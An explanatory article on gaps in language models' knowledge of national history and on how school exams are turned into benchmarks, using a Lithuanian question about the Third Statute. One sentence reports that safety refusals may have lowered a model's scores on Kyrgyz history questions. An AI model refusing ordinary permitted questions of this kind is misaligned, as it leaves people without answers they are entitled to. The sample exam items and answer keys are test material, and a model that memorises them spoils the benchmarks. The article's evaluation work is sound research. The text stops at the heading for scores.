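# Cultural and regional bias in what language models know of national history, and how it is tested

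## What does it mean for a model to know one nation's history less well than another's?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A developer builds one by making it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve the predictions. The model learns facts about Napoleon or the Peace of Westphalia from this text, where they usually appear many times and in many wordings. Because the text covers languages and countries very unevenly, models tend to answer history questions about some countries better than about others, and the same question can get a different answer in another language. Researchers look for such gaps with questions from national school exams.

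One of these questions, from a Lithuanian history exam, appears as a sample in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for Baltic and Nordic languages* (Kostiuk, Vitman and colleagues, 2025): "In which language was the Third Statute of Lithuania written?" The options are Lithuanian, Polish, Latin and Ruthenian, and the correct answer in the answer key is Ruthenian.

The Statute was the legal code of the Grand Duchy of Lithuania, a state that at its height covered today's Lithuania and Belarus and much of Ukraine. It became law in 1529, was revised in 1566 and 1588, and stayed in force until 1840, as Plateris recounts in the journal *Lituanus*. The 1588 version is the Third Statute. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine describes its language, the Ruthenian of the state chancellery, as a mixture of Church Slavonic, Ukrainian and Belarusian. The wording of the question makes it harder, because someone who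 knows nothing about the Grand Duchy will probably guess, wrongly, that a Lithuanian law was written in Lithuanian.

### Five ways to get it wrong

Suppose a model picks Lithuanian. It loses the mark, and the mark alone gives no clue to the cause.

The simplest explanation is that the model never learned the fact, because the training text lacked it or mentioned it too rarely. This is not very likely for the Statute in a large model, since English-language reference works state the answer plainly. It is much more likely for a local uprising or a minor interwar politician whom only Lithuanian textbooks discuss.

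A model may also have learned a fact but fail to recall it in the language of the question. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) describes recall across languages in two steps. The model maps the words of the question onto concepts that its languages share, which resemble English most closely, then puts the answer it finds there into the user's language. Either step can fail. The model may not connect the Estonian name of the Statute with what it learned from English pages about it, or it may find the right concept but lack the right Estonian word. *PolyFact* (2026), which compares training methods meant to make recall more even, cites several studies of models' inner workings that trace gaps between languages to these two failures and not necessarily to missing knowledge. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) adds that a fact may be easier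 to reach in one script or cultural context than in another.

A multiple-choice question removes part of this difficulty, because the model must recognise the Estonian word for "Ruthenian" among the options but need not produce it. Suppose the model correctly picks D in English but picks A in Estonian. One such pair is weak evidence that it has the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked in Estonian, because the D may have been a lucky guess.

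A model can also fail because it misreads the question, even if it has learned which language the lawyers of 1588 used. If it handles the question's language poorly, it might take the question to be about a later edition and choose Polish, since a Polish translation of the Statute appeared afterwards. Poor reading would also lower the model's marks in a physics exam, whereas trouble retrieving facts about the Grand Duchy would not.

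Wrong answers can also come from faults outside the model. Researchers who want to ask a Lithuanian question in Finnish or Arabic have to translate it, and Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, warn that a single mistranslated option changes the whole problem. In the Statute question, for example, the correct option in Lithuanian is "Rusėnų". If a translation program rendered it as "Russian", the correct answer would no longer be among the options, and even a model that knew the fact could not choose it. When Kostiuk and colleagues had native speakers check samples of their machine translations, the checkers approved only 77% of them on average.

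Finally, people may dispute the answer key. "Ruthenian" is the usual English term, but *Statute of the Grand Duchy of Lithuania* (2020), a text from a Russian research institute, calls the same language "West Russian" and finds elements of Old Belarusian and Old Ukrainian in it. The National Library of Belarus counts the Statute of 1588 among the monuments of Belarusian legal, literary and linguistic culture. This hardly matters in the exam question, because the options include no rival name for the language and a model can reach Ruthenian by elimination. If "Belarusian" replaced "Latin" as an option, however, the question would have two answers that a historian could defend.

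Of these five causes, only a missing fact justifies saying plainly that a model does not know the history. A fact that the model has but cannot reach is a borderline case. A pupil in Vilnius who asks in Lithuanian gets a wrong answer either way, but the developer needs to know the cause to fix it. If the fact is missing, the remedy is more text about Lithuanian history. If it is out of reach, the remedy is a better connection between Lithuanian and the languages in which the model already has the fact. To show that a model knows one nation's history less well than another's, a researcher must therefore show that the gap in scores remains after accounting for the language, the translation, the answer key and the difficulty of the questions.

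### Languages, questions and scores

A high-resource language has a great deal of digital text available for training, and a low-resource language has little. English is the extreme example of a high-resource language. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. Its *Usage of Lithuanian as content language broken down by data center providers* (2026) put Lithuanian at 0.2% in July, so there are a couple of hundred English sites for every Lithuanian one.

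These are counts of websites, and developers train models on a selection from the web with books and other material added, so the language shares in a given model's training text will differ. The shares also depend on the counting method. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20%, barely ahead of Chinese. Lithuanian, with some three million speakers, has a small share of the web by any method. Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of the web are used in many training datasets, describes English-language content as overrepresented, and in December 2024 it launched a project to collect more pages in other languages.

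The share of a model's training text written in a country's language is separate from the share about that country. New Zealand is a small country, but its historians write in English, so the training text of a mainly English model will include their work. Lithuanian is a small language, but there is a modest literature about Lithuania in English, including *Lituanus*. A model can therefore learn a good deal of Lithuanian history without being very good at Lithuanian, and it can be fluent in Spanish after training on little text about Paraguay. A question's "own language" is the main language of the country it is about, such as Lithuanian for the question on the Statute or Polish for one on the Polish partitions.

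School history exams are useful because they include both national-history questions, which cover the country that set the exam, and general-history questions, which cover other countries or the world. A question on the causes of the French Revolution, for example, is general history in any exam set outside France. The same examiners write both kinds for the same pupils, so comparing a model's scores on the two is fairer than comparing its scores on two unrelated tests.

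Comparing the two requires a rule for separating national history from general history. Kostiuk and colleagues counted a question as Lithuanian if it mentioned Lithuania or a Lithuanian historical figure, or if it concerned a state that Lithuania belonged to or that occupied it, such as the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth or the Soviet Union after 1940. Under that rule, a question on Soviet policy in 1950 is national history, but one on Soviet policy in 1930 is general history unless it names Lithuania. Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, labelled each question of a Polish school-leaving exam by hand as Polish or global history. Another team might classify some questions in either study differently, which would change the scores for each category.

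The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. On questions with four options, blind guessing is right one time in four on average, so a model that scores 25%, the chance level, has shown no knowledge. A model that guesses every answer on a 100-question test will get between 17 and 33 right in about 95 runs out of 100. Scores can also fall below 25% because some researchers, including Kostiuk and colleagues, count a reply as wrong when they cannot extract a single answer letter from it.

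Guessing flatters weak models and so hides part of the gap between two countries. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4.

If a model knows 60% of the answers about one country and 40% of those about another, and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected scores are 70% and 55%. A difference of 20 percentage points in knowledge therefore produces a difference of only 15 in accuracy. The formula is a rough guide, because real models seldom guess blindly. A model that can rule out Latin and Polish on the Statute question, for example, has an even chance of answering correctly from partial knowledge.

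### Three things called bias

People who write about language models use the word "bias" for three faults with different causes, and a model can have one without the others.

One meaning is that the model knows more about some countries than others. For example, a user asks every question in English, and the model does better on French history than on Lithuanian history. To detect this, a researcher asks about different countries in the same language.

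A model can also perform unequally across languages, as when it answers the question about the Statute correctly in English but wrongly in Latvian. To test for this, the researcher keeps the question fixed and changes the language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a study of everyday knowledge, separates the language of the question from the type of knowledge it calls for. One part of its test covers six languages, and another sorts questions in French into 24 categories.

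In ordinary use, a model's weaker knowledge of a country's history and its weaker command of that country's language occur together. If a pupil in Kaunas who asks about Lithuania in Lithuanian gets worse answers than a pupil in Manchester who asks about England in English, the comparison cannot show whether the cause is the country or the language, and quite possibly it is both.

The remaining sense of the word concerns one-sided accounts of events that countries dispute, which a model may give even if it gets every date right. It could describe the Statute purely as a Belarusian monument, or purely as a Lithuanian achievement, and still answer the exam question correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure of this fault, because the dispute is partly about what the answer key should contain, and an exam written in one country normally uses that country's version. Detecting it therefore requires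 different tests from those used to find gaps in knowledge. More training text will not necessarily correct it, since the added text may be one-sided too.

### Who gets the worse answers

Pupils are the obvious group to be misled by a model's wrong answers about history. In 2025, PISA, a survey and test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 46% of students in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that only 14% had never or almost never used AI for any of the schoolwork covered by the survey. Preliminary research on a new topic was the second most common purpose, after the general "to help me learn". A pupil who is new to the history of the Grand Duchy has nothing to check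 a wrong answer against. About six in ten students reported that lessons had required them to judge the quality of AI-generated information, though socio-economically disadvantaged students reported this less often.

Lithuania is part of this trend. In January 2026 the Ministry of Education, Science and Sport announced the renewal of 330,000 software licences for pupils, with access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat added (*Guidelines on the use of AI have been developed*, 2026). The number with access is uncertain, because the public broadcaster LRT (2026) quoted a vice minister as giving a figure of more than 30,000 for teachers and pupils together. In the ministry's survey, about 68% of teachers used AI for their work, and almost three in four of those used it to prepare lessons, curricula or other documents. A mistake in a lesson plan can reach a whole class, including pupils who don't use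 chatbots.

These figures are evidence of exposure but not of harm. PISA tests science, mathematics and reading, not history, and the Lithuanian teachers who use AI most teach computing, economics and life skills. A Lithuanian pupil with good English can also use the model in English, which may avoid the problem of its weak Lithuanian. But this doesn't help with facts the model never learned, or help classmates whose English is poor.

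## How is a school history exam turned into a test for language models?

A national history exam saves researchers much of the work of writing a test. Professional examiners have already written the questions in the country's own language, kept them to a published curriculum and issued an official answer key. Some exams also have records of how human candidates did. But the examiners wrote for pupils reading a printed paper, and they did not try to match the difficulty of other countries' exams. To test a language model on the questions, researchers must collect the papers, drop the questions that depend on an image, label the rest, translate them if they want to compare languages, write a prompt, find the answer in the model's reply and score it. A careless choice at any step can create a score gap between countries or languages that does not reflect the model's knowledge, or hide a real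 one.

### Collecting the papers

Hardalov, Mihaylov and colleagues (2020) built *EXAMS* from state school-leaving exams set by education ministries. They downloaded the PDFs by year and subject, converted them to text, and used pattern-matching to separate the questions, options and correct answers. They also reviewed every question by hand, because a program that reads a PDF can cut an option in half or lose a symbol. The dataset has 24,143 multiple-choice questions in 16 languages. The Lithuanian part has 593 questions from two subjects, and the Polish part has 1,971 from one. A model's Polish and Lithuanian scores may therefore be scores in different subjects.

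*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) has 197,243 questions from 52 countries, and draws on professional certificates and driving tests as well as school and university exams. About 40% of the questions came from earlier datasets, including *EXAMS*, so similar results on *INCLUDE* and *EXAMS* are not fully independent evidence. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has more than 220,000 questions from 86 countries.

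Other benchmarks focus on one country. *ZNO-Eval* (Syromiatnikov, Ruvinskaya and Troynina, 2024) contains Ukraine's standardised school-leaving tests, including 48 on the history of Ukraine. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains questions from Korean licence tests, civil-service tests and university entrance exams, and Korean history is one of its 45 subjects. KyrgyzMMLU, part of *KyrgyzLLM-Bench* (Turatali, Turdubaeva and colleagues, 2026), uses questions from Kyrgyzstan's national university entrance test, obtained officially from the education ministry.

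| Dataset | Whole dataset | History part | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EXAMS* | 24,143 questions, 16 languages | One of 24 subjects | Three to five options |
| *INCLUDE* | 197,243 questions, 44 languages | National and world history exams | Four options in the subsets for testing models |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Over 220,000 questions, 91 languages | 20,936 questions | Four options |
| *ZNO-Eval* | Four school subjects, in Ukrainian | 2,640 questions, of which models answered 120 | Single answer, matching, ordering events, three right answers out of seven |
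| *KMMLU* | 35,030 test questions, in Korean | Korean history, at least 100 questions | Four options |
| KyrgyzMMLU | 7,977 questions, in Kyrgyz | 440 questions on Kyrgyz history | One right option, out of five in the published sample |

Even with an official answer key, a dataset can contain errors introduced when researchers copy and reformat the exam papers. Son and colleagues made their collection public for six months before finalising it. Users reported five issues in that time, and the team changed 741 questions in response.

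Exams rarely come with human scores, though these are perhaps the most useful data they can supply for this subject. If a model does worse on national history than on general history, the national questions may be harder, and pupils' results on the same questions would help to show whether they are. Son and colleagues found results from real candidates for about 90% of their exams, with an average accuracy of 62.6%. They then built the test set from the questions with the lowest human accuracy, which keeps it difficult for strong models. GPT-4, now a very old model, got 35% on the Korean-history part, and HyperCLOVA X, a model built for Korean, got 44%. Korean candidates often missed these questions too, so the scores are a poor measure of how well either model knew the ordinary school syllabus. The candidates also differ from exam to exam, since some exams are for licences that require nine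 years of work experience.

The main problem with exams is that they lack a common scale. *INCLUDE-2.0* has questions from Lithuania and Poland, but the two sets come from different exams with different subjects and levels of difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues ask users not to use them to compare a model's knowledge across countries. A model that scores 80% on one country's exam and 70% on another's may know both histories equally well. Even within one exam, examiners may have expected more detail about their own country than about others.

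### Questions that need a picture

History exams contain many maps, cartoons, posters and photographs. To test a model on text alone, Hardalov and colleagues listed words such as "map", "table" and "picture" in each language and removed the questions that contained them. This filter and the manual review together removed about 17% of the questions they had collected.

Filtering with a word list takes little work, but it can remove usable questions and keep unusable ones. It would discard a question on how the Congress of Vienna redrew the map of Europe, which a model can answer from text alone. It would keep "Who is the ruler shown here?", which can't be answered without the portrait. Losing usable questions only makes the test smaller, but a model can only guess at the unusable ones, which pulls its score towards the chance level. For both editions of *INCLUDE*, native speakers filtered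 the questions by hand and made sure that any question about a historical document or other passage included the text.

Syromiatnikov and colleagues replaced images with written descriptions where they could and skipped the remaining image questions. A description can change what a question measures. A pupil has to recognise a church from a photograph, but a description such as "a white baroque church with green domes in Kyiv" already gives the model the style and the city. Because of the skipped questions, no model could earn full marks, so the team reported a "max solvable" score, the most a model could earn, beside the official maximum. The skipped questions also make it unfair to compare a model's percentage with pupils' results on the whole paper.

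Researchers often change the answer options too. For the test subsets of *INCLUDE*, Romanou and colleagues left out questions with fewer than four options and cut the extra options from questions with more. Going from five options to four raises the chance level from 20% to 25%. It can also make a question much easier if the discarded option was the one that tempted people. Hardalov and colleagues shuffled the options instead, so that a model could not benefit from a pattern such as choosing B when uncertain. Shuffling is sensible, but it spoils any question with an option like "both A and B".

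### Deciding which questions are about the nation

Kostiuk and colleagues used a keyword rule to separate questions on Lithuanian history from those on general history. Such rules are easy to repeat and check. But a rule that relies on names will miss a question that asks about a Lithuanian event without mentioning Lithuania, unless the researchers have also listed the event.

Labelling whole exams takes even less work. Romanou and colleagues had almost two thousand exams to sort, so they gave each exam in *INCLUDE* one label, based largely on its title. Every question in an "Armenian history" exam was labelled cultural, and every question in a "World History" exam was labelled "region-implicit", meaning that it may need some regional context. A question about Armenia in a "World History" exam would therefore get the wrong label.

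The most expensive method is to have people judge each question. For each of five languages (Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, took 100 questions from tests written in that language and paid three native-speaking language professionals to judge every question independently. They mainly judged whether a question was culture-specific or culture-agnostic, and all three agreed on 91% of the Estonian questions, 80% of the Lithuanian and 65% of the Norwegian. They found it harder to name the kind of knowledge a question needed (regional, cultural, dialect or none). All three gave the same answer for only 36 of the 100 Lithuanian questions, and they gave three different answers for 13.

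A question can be labelled culture-specific without being about the country that set the exam. One annotator gave this label to a Lithuanian exam question about Napoleon's rule in France because it requires knowledge of France, but in a Lithuanian exam it is a general-history question. A researcher who treated "culture-specific" as meaning "about Lithuania" would mix national and general-history questions and probably underestimate the difference between them.

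### The four types in INCLUDE-2.0

In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues replaced the exam-level labels with a label for each question. They sort questions into four types according to whether the answer depends on a place and how widely people have written about it.

A region-agnostic question has the same answer everywhere and is not about a particular place. Most examples come from mathematics or science. History exams have few, but "To which century does the year 1588 belong?" would qualify.

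The accepted answer to a region-conditional question depends on the country. Typical examples are speed limits and voting ages, but the definition also covers disputed events and historical interpretations that differ between national curricula. One historical example is whether the Soviet Union occupied Lithuania in 1940 or Lithuania joined it lawfully, since Lithuanian and Soviet textbooks gave opposite answers.

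Region-anchored questions are about a particular place and have one fixed answer, which major English-language reference works also record. An example is the question of what year Lithuania declared independence from the Soviet Union (1990). The question about the language of the Third Statute is probably another.

Region-embedded questions are also about a place and have one fixed answer, but the facts appear mainly in local-language or specialised sources. A question about the leader of a small peasant revolt would be region-embedded if only Lithuanian historians had written about him.

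GPT-5.5 assigned these labels by following written instructions. The definition of region-conditional questions includes disputed history, but the instructions list only laws, licences, school grading and similar rules as typical cases, and they list "major national historical events" under region-anchored. As a result, many disputed questions may well be labelled region-anchored, as if their answers were uncontested.

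The distinction between anchored and embedded questions is also imprecise, because the labeller has to estimate whether English-language reference works cover a fact. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent measure of this. GPT-5.5, which is both the labeller and one of the models tested, may tend to label a fact obscure when it can't answer the question itself. If so, low scores on region-embedded questions would partly reflect how the labeller chose them.

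### How far to trust the labels

To check the labels in *INCLUDE-2.0*, two people independently labelled a sample of 100 questions, 25 of each type, working from English translations. The usual summary of such a check is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Romanou and colleagues report in their main text that human and model labels agree on 76% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.676. With four roughly equal groups, two people labelling at random would agree about 26% of the time, and (0.76 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26) gives 0.676. The appendix, however, gives these two figures for agreement between the two human annotators, and reports 79.5% agreement between people and the model, with a kappa of 0.727. On a sample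 of 100, the discrepancy makes little practical difference. The labels are good enough for comparing large groups of questions but not for relying on any single question's label.

Agreement is better when the choice is simpler. When GPT-5.2 sorted the 500 questions from Thellmann and colleagues into culture-specific and culture-agnostic, it matched the majority of the three human judges on 90.6%. It missed only about 12 of the 319 questions that the judges considered culture-specific, but wrongly labelled as culture-specific about 35 of the 181 that they considered agnostic. On questions from an English-language test, it matched human labels only 73.3% of the time, apparently because American assumptions are easy to overlook. Checking a model's labels on one kind of test therefore does not show that its labels on another are reliable.

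Labelling errors usually shrink a real gap. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on national history and 90% on general history, and one question in ten in each group really belongs to the other. The measured scores will be about 72% and 88%, so the 20-point gap looks like 16. This assumes that the mislabelled questions are typical of the group they really belong to. If the labeller tends to mistake hard general-history questions for national ones, the errors can widen the gap instead.

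### What translation does to a score

*INCLUDE-2.0* used GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English, with instructions to preserve the difficulty, add no hints, keep the options in order and leave names unchanged unless English has a standard form. People did not check all of the translations. The instruction about names matters for history questions. For example, Lithuanian textbooks call one sixteenth-century ruler Žygimantas Augustas, but English books call him Sigismund II Augustus. Keeping the Lithuanian name would be faithful to the wording but would make the question much harder to answer.

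A translation can also leave a name in its original script. Son and colleagues print a sample question from the Korean-history part with an English version for their readers. The English version leaves the name of the state, Daehanguk, in Korean script and explains it only as a nation that existed on the Korean Peninsula, which could describe several. They tested models on the Korean text, so this did not affect the scores. If a researcher tested models on the English version, the question would partly measure whether they can read Korean.

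The damage to a score is easy to estimate. Let a be a model's accuracy on sound four-option questions, and suppose that translation ruins a share f of them, so that the model can only guess. It keeps its accuracy on the rest, and its new score is

(1 − f)a + 0.25f = a − f(a − 0.25).

The loss is therefore f(a − 0.25). If translation ruins 5% of the questions, a model that would have scored 90% loses 0.05 × 0.65, or about 3 points. A model that would have scored 40% loses less than 1 point, because it was getting many of those questions wrong anyway. Bad translation lowers the scores of good models more than those of weak ones, which narrows the gap between them.

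The loss can be larger if a mistranslation points to a wrong answer. When "Ruthenian" becomes "Russian", a model that knows the history may choose a wrong option every time. It then scores lower than it would by guessing, and the loss can reach f × a, or 4.5 points in the example.

This error is also easy to mistake for an effect that researchers are looking for. Only the Finnish and Arabic versions contain translation errors, because the questions were originally written in Lithuanian. A model with exactly the same knowledge in all three languages would therefore score highest in Lithuanian, as if it recalled Lithuanian history better in the country's own language. Translation can also damage some groups of questions more than others. Local names and offices are harder to translate than "the French Revolution", so national-history questions may well be affected more. If translation ruined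 10% of the national questions and 2% of the general ones, a model with a true score of 90% on both would appear about 5 points worse at national history.

Official translations avoid some of this. Croatia, Hungary and North Macedonia let pupils sit certain exams in minority or foreign languages, and Hardalov and colleagues found 9,857 pairs of matching questions in these exams, including 1,403 in Macedonian and Albanian. Exam authorities have a strong reason to translate accurately, since pupils' grades depend on it. But they choose the languages to suit their pupils, so a researcher who wants Lithuanian history questions in Arabic still has to commission a translation.

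### The prompt and the reply

The prompt, which is the text a model receives, usually contains instructions, the question and the answer options. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou and colleagues named the country the question came from, let the model reason before answering, and asked for the final letter inside a tag. Naming the country matters when the accepted answer depends on it, as with a question in Spanish about "the war of independence", which could come from any of a dozen countries.

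Some researchers also show the model a few solved questions first, which can change its score considerably. On the 440 Kyrgyz history questions, Turatali and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 42.5% without examples and 53.2% with five. The examples may have helped it recall facts, or only answer in the expected form. A fair comparison of two countries or languages needs the same setup for both.

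Next, a program has to find the chosen letter in the reply, and it can fail even when the model has answered correctly. Romanou and colleagues tested this by varying the maximum length of GPT-4o's replies, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When they raised the limit from 50 tokens to 512, its average score on *INCLUDE* rose by 3.1 points, but its score in Uzbek rose by 17.2 and in Armenian by 13.1. In those languages the model tended to explain the background before giving its answer, and the short limit cut it off. Much of what looked like a large gap in knowledge under the short limit was therefore due to the length of the replies.

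Differences between alphabets can also cause scoring errors. Ukrainian exams label their options А, Б, В, Г, Д, as does the sample question in KyrgyzMMLU. The third letter, В, looks exactly like the Latin B, which labels the second option in an English-style list. A scoring program that confuses the two will reject correct answers and accept some incorrect ones.

How to extract an answer from a badly formatted reply is a judgement call. Romanou and colleagues at first accepted only a letter in the proper tag. After looking at the replies, they added a more lenient rule that also accepts a bare letter or a phrase such as "the answer is C". Strict extraction lowers a model's score for poor formatting, which may be more common in languages the model handles badly. Lenient extraction risks counting a letter that the model mentioned only to reject. For *ZNO-Eval*, Syromiatnikov and colleagues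 counted the first answer whenever a model gave too many, which carries the same risk.

A model may also refuse to answer, which fails a pupil who wants an answer but does not show that the model lacks the fact. Refusals may be more common in history exams than in chemistry exams because history exams deal with massacres, deportations and dictators. Turatali and colleagues warn that safety refusals affected the scores of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 57% on a sample of 100 Kyrgyz history questions when given no examples and 79% when given five. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from refusals.

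### How precise is the score?

Accuracy works for questions with one right answer, but other formats need different scoring rules. Some history tasks in *ZNO-Eval* require choosing the three correct statements out of seven. There are 35 possible combinations, so blind guessing earns full marks less than 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question. A score of 60% on these tasks is therefore much more impressive than 60% on ordinary multiple choice, and the two are not directly comparable.

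Every exam is also only a sample of what the examiners could have asked. A model might do well because this year's paper happened to favour the topics it knows. For accuracy a on n questions, the usual 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

For an accuracy of 75% on 275 questions, the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the long-run accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 80%. At the same accuracy, the margin is almost 8 points for the 120 questions on which Syromiatnikov and colleagues scored their models, and between 8 and 9 points for 100 questions. If the Korean-history part of *KMMLU* has only the minimum of 100 questions, HyperCLOVA X's 9-point lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

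The margin of error on the difference between two groups of questions is wider than on either score, because both scores are uncertain. With 275 national and 275 general questions and accuracy near 75% on each, a gap of less than about 7 points is weak evidence of a real difference. Many reported gaps between neighbouring languages or subjects are smaller than that.

Researchers can compare a model's scores in two languages more precisely when they ask the same questions in both. They can ignore the questions that the model gets right in both or wrong in both, and look only at the ones it gets right in one language. Suppose that, out of 275 questions, a model answers 20 correctly only in Lithuanian and 10 correctly only in English. It scores 3.6 percentage points higher in Lithuanian. But if the language made no difference, each of those 30 questions would be like a coin toss, and 30 tosses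 give a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Romanou and colleagues use this comparison, known as McNemar's test, for each model and language in *INCLUDE-2.0*.

These margins don't account for bad translations, wrong labels or lost answers. A larger test reduces sampling error, but not systematic error.

### When the model has seen the paper

Exam authorities publish old papers and answer keys online for pupils to practise on, so a model's training text may include the exact questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions, its accuracy rises from a to a + c(1 − a). With 10% memorised, a model that would have scored 75% gets 77.5%.

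Memorised answers cause a modest error in a single score, but they can distort a comparison between languages. The leaked paper is in the original language, while a Finnish translation that a researcher made last month is not online. Memorisation may therefore help most in the country's own language, which again looks like better recall of national history in that language. It affects comparisons between national and general history less, since both kinds of question come from the same leaked papers.

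Collecting new material from the web does not solve the problem of contamination. Romanou and colleagues estimated contamination for four models on a subset of *INCLUDE*. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated rate was 0.29 over the whole subset and 0.25 over the newly collected questions alone. Those questions were new to researchers, but the exams they came from may have been online for years. For *KMMLU*, Son and colleagues checked whether models could recall the test questions and found that they could not. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can learn an answer from a practice site without being able to recite the question. The surest protection is to use an exam that pupils sat after the developer had finished collecting training text, but this works for only one generation of models, and a single year's exam has few questions.

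Shuffling the options prevents a model from scoring by memorising the letter of the correct option, but it may still have memorised the answer itself. Removing the options, as on the Polish exam that Trzoss and colleagues used, also prevents it from recognising the answer or working by elimination. However, the answers are then harder to mark. If the expected answer is "Ruthenian", someone must decide whether "Old Belarusian" or "the chancery Slavonic of the Grand Duchy" should also get the mark. They must also decide whether a misspelt name in Estonian counts as an error in history or in language.

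The effect of a question's format can also be hard to separate from the effect of its subject. Only one of the native benchmarks that Thellmann and colleagues studied had no answer options. It was also the one most focused on national facts, with 1,292 questions about Swedish people and events. Thellmann and colleagues therefore could not fully tell whether its results differed from the others because of the Swedish content or the open answers. Testing the same questions with and without answer options would separate the two effects.

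## What happened when Lithuanian history questions were asked in nine languages?

Lithuania's neighbours share much of its past. Swedish armies fought on its territory, and Latvia and Estonia, like Lithuania, spent long periods under Russian and then Soviet rule. Text in their languages may well cover some of the same events. According to the shared-context hypothesis, a model therefore answers questions about a country's history better in the languages of countries with a related history or culture. Kostiuk and colleagues expected this to hold for Lithuania and, for a workshop in Tallinn in March 2025, tested it by asking models the same exam questions in nine languages. Newer models have since superseded all the ones they used, so the scores are useful as an early test of the hypothesis but not as a guide to what a chatbot knows now.

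### The questions and the prompt

The Lithuanian questions in *EXAMS* cover history and geology. Kostiuk and colleagues took the history questions and removed by hand any that needed an image, which left 550. They then divided these into national and general history. They do not report the size of each half, but they give a merged score for all 550 questions beside the two separate ones, and this narrows it down. Qwen2.5 7b, for example, scored 64% in English on national history, 83% on general history and 73% on both together. If w is the share of national questions, then

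64w + 83(1 − w) = 73,

which gives a w of about 0.53. Rounding makes any single estimate loose. Taken together, though, the scores of the multilingual models fit only a share between about 47% and 53%, or 260 to 290 national questions. An even split is also the rule in the first part of the current state exam, according to *2025–2026 mokslo metų istorijos valstybinis brandos egzaminas*, a guide on a Lithuanian school's website, although the questions in *EXAMS* come from older papers.

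Each prompt began with instructions in English, followed by four solved questions in the language being tested and then the question itself. The solved questions were all about Lithuania after 2020, so they did not overlap with the exam. They may have suggested that the next question was also about Lithuania, which would help mainly on the national half. A reply without a single clear answer letter counted as wrong.

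Kostiuk and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and seven open multilingual models: four versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and Mistral Nemo. The "72b" in a name such as Qwen2.5 72b means that the model has 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Their abstract lists an eighth open multilingual model, Mistral 7b, but they report no scores for it. They also tested five models trained specially for Nordic languages.

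### Once translated, twice translated

In the main text, Kostiuk and colleagues say they translated the questions from Lithuanian into English, and from English into the other seven languages. But the appendix adds that ChatGPT translated poorly into Latvian and Estonian, so they used DeepL, a commercial translation service, to translate directly from Lithuanian into those two. The Lithuanian questions therefore kept the examiners' own wording, while the English, Latvian and Estonian versions were translated once and the Danish, Swedish, Finnish, Ukrainian and Arabic versions twice.

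Two native speakers of each language checked 100 translated questions apiece, 20 of which both of them saw.

| Language | Translated from | Approved by each checker | Agreement on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Lithuanian | 89 and 82 | 75% |
| Latvian | Lithuanian | 73 and 57 | 70% |
| Estonian | Lithuanian | 87 and 46 | 55% |
| Swedish | English | 99 and 94 | 90% |
| Danish | English | 91 and 59 | 60% |
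| Finnish | English | 78 and 67 | 73% |
| Ukrainian | English | 90 and 70 | 75% |
| Arabic | English | 72 and 79 | 65% |

Average approval was 77%, ranging from 65% for Latvian to more than 96% for Swedish. Approval also depended heavily on the checker. One Estonian speaker approved 87 questions and the other only 46. Two people with those approval rates would agree about 47% of the time by chance, and these two agreed 55% of the time, which gives a kappa of only about 0.15. For Danish, the kappa is even lower, at about 0.06.

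For the five languages translated by way of English, the checkers compared the translation with the English version, not the Lithuanian original. If the English version had "Russian" where the exam has "Rusėnų", a Swedish checker would rightly approve "ryska", but the question would still be mistranslated. A rough correction is to multiply the approval rates for the two steps. About 85% of the English translations passed, so the combined rate is about 83% for Swedish and between 62% and 65% for Danish, Finnish and Arabic. Latvian and Estonian, at 65% and 67%, then look no worse than those three. This correction assumes that errors at the two steps are independent, and the checkers' disagreements also affect it.

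A question can still be answerable when the checkers reject its translation. On national history, GPT-4o scored 91% in Lithuanian and 85% in Estonian. If it had been left guessing on the third of Estonian questions that the checkers rejected, it would have scored about 69%. It also did slightly better in Danish than in Swedish, although the checkers liked the Swedish translations far more. But even a few bad translations could explain the smaller differences between languages. If translation made only 6% of the questions unanswerable, GPT-4o would lose 4 points, the full gap between its Lithuanian and Swedish scores. The checkers saw equal numbers of national and general questions, but Kostiuk and colleagues report only the totals, so it is unclear whether the national questions were translated worse.

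GPT-4o was also one of the two translators, and it may find its own wording easier to read than other models do.

A researcher could measure how much machine translation lowers a model's score, at least in Ukrainian. *Завдання державного випускного іспиту* (Nacionalinė švietimo agentūra, 2022) is the Lithuanian education agency's own Ukrainian version of the June 2022 state history exam. The researcher could compare the model's score on this version with its score on a machine translation of the same exam into Ukrainian.

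### The scores

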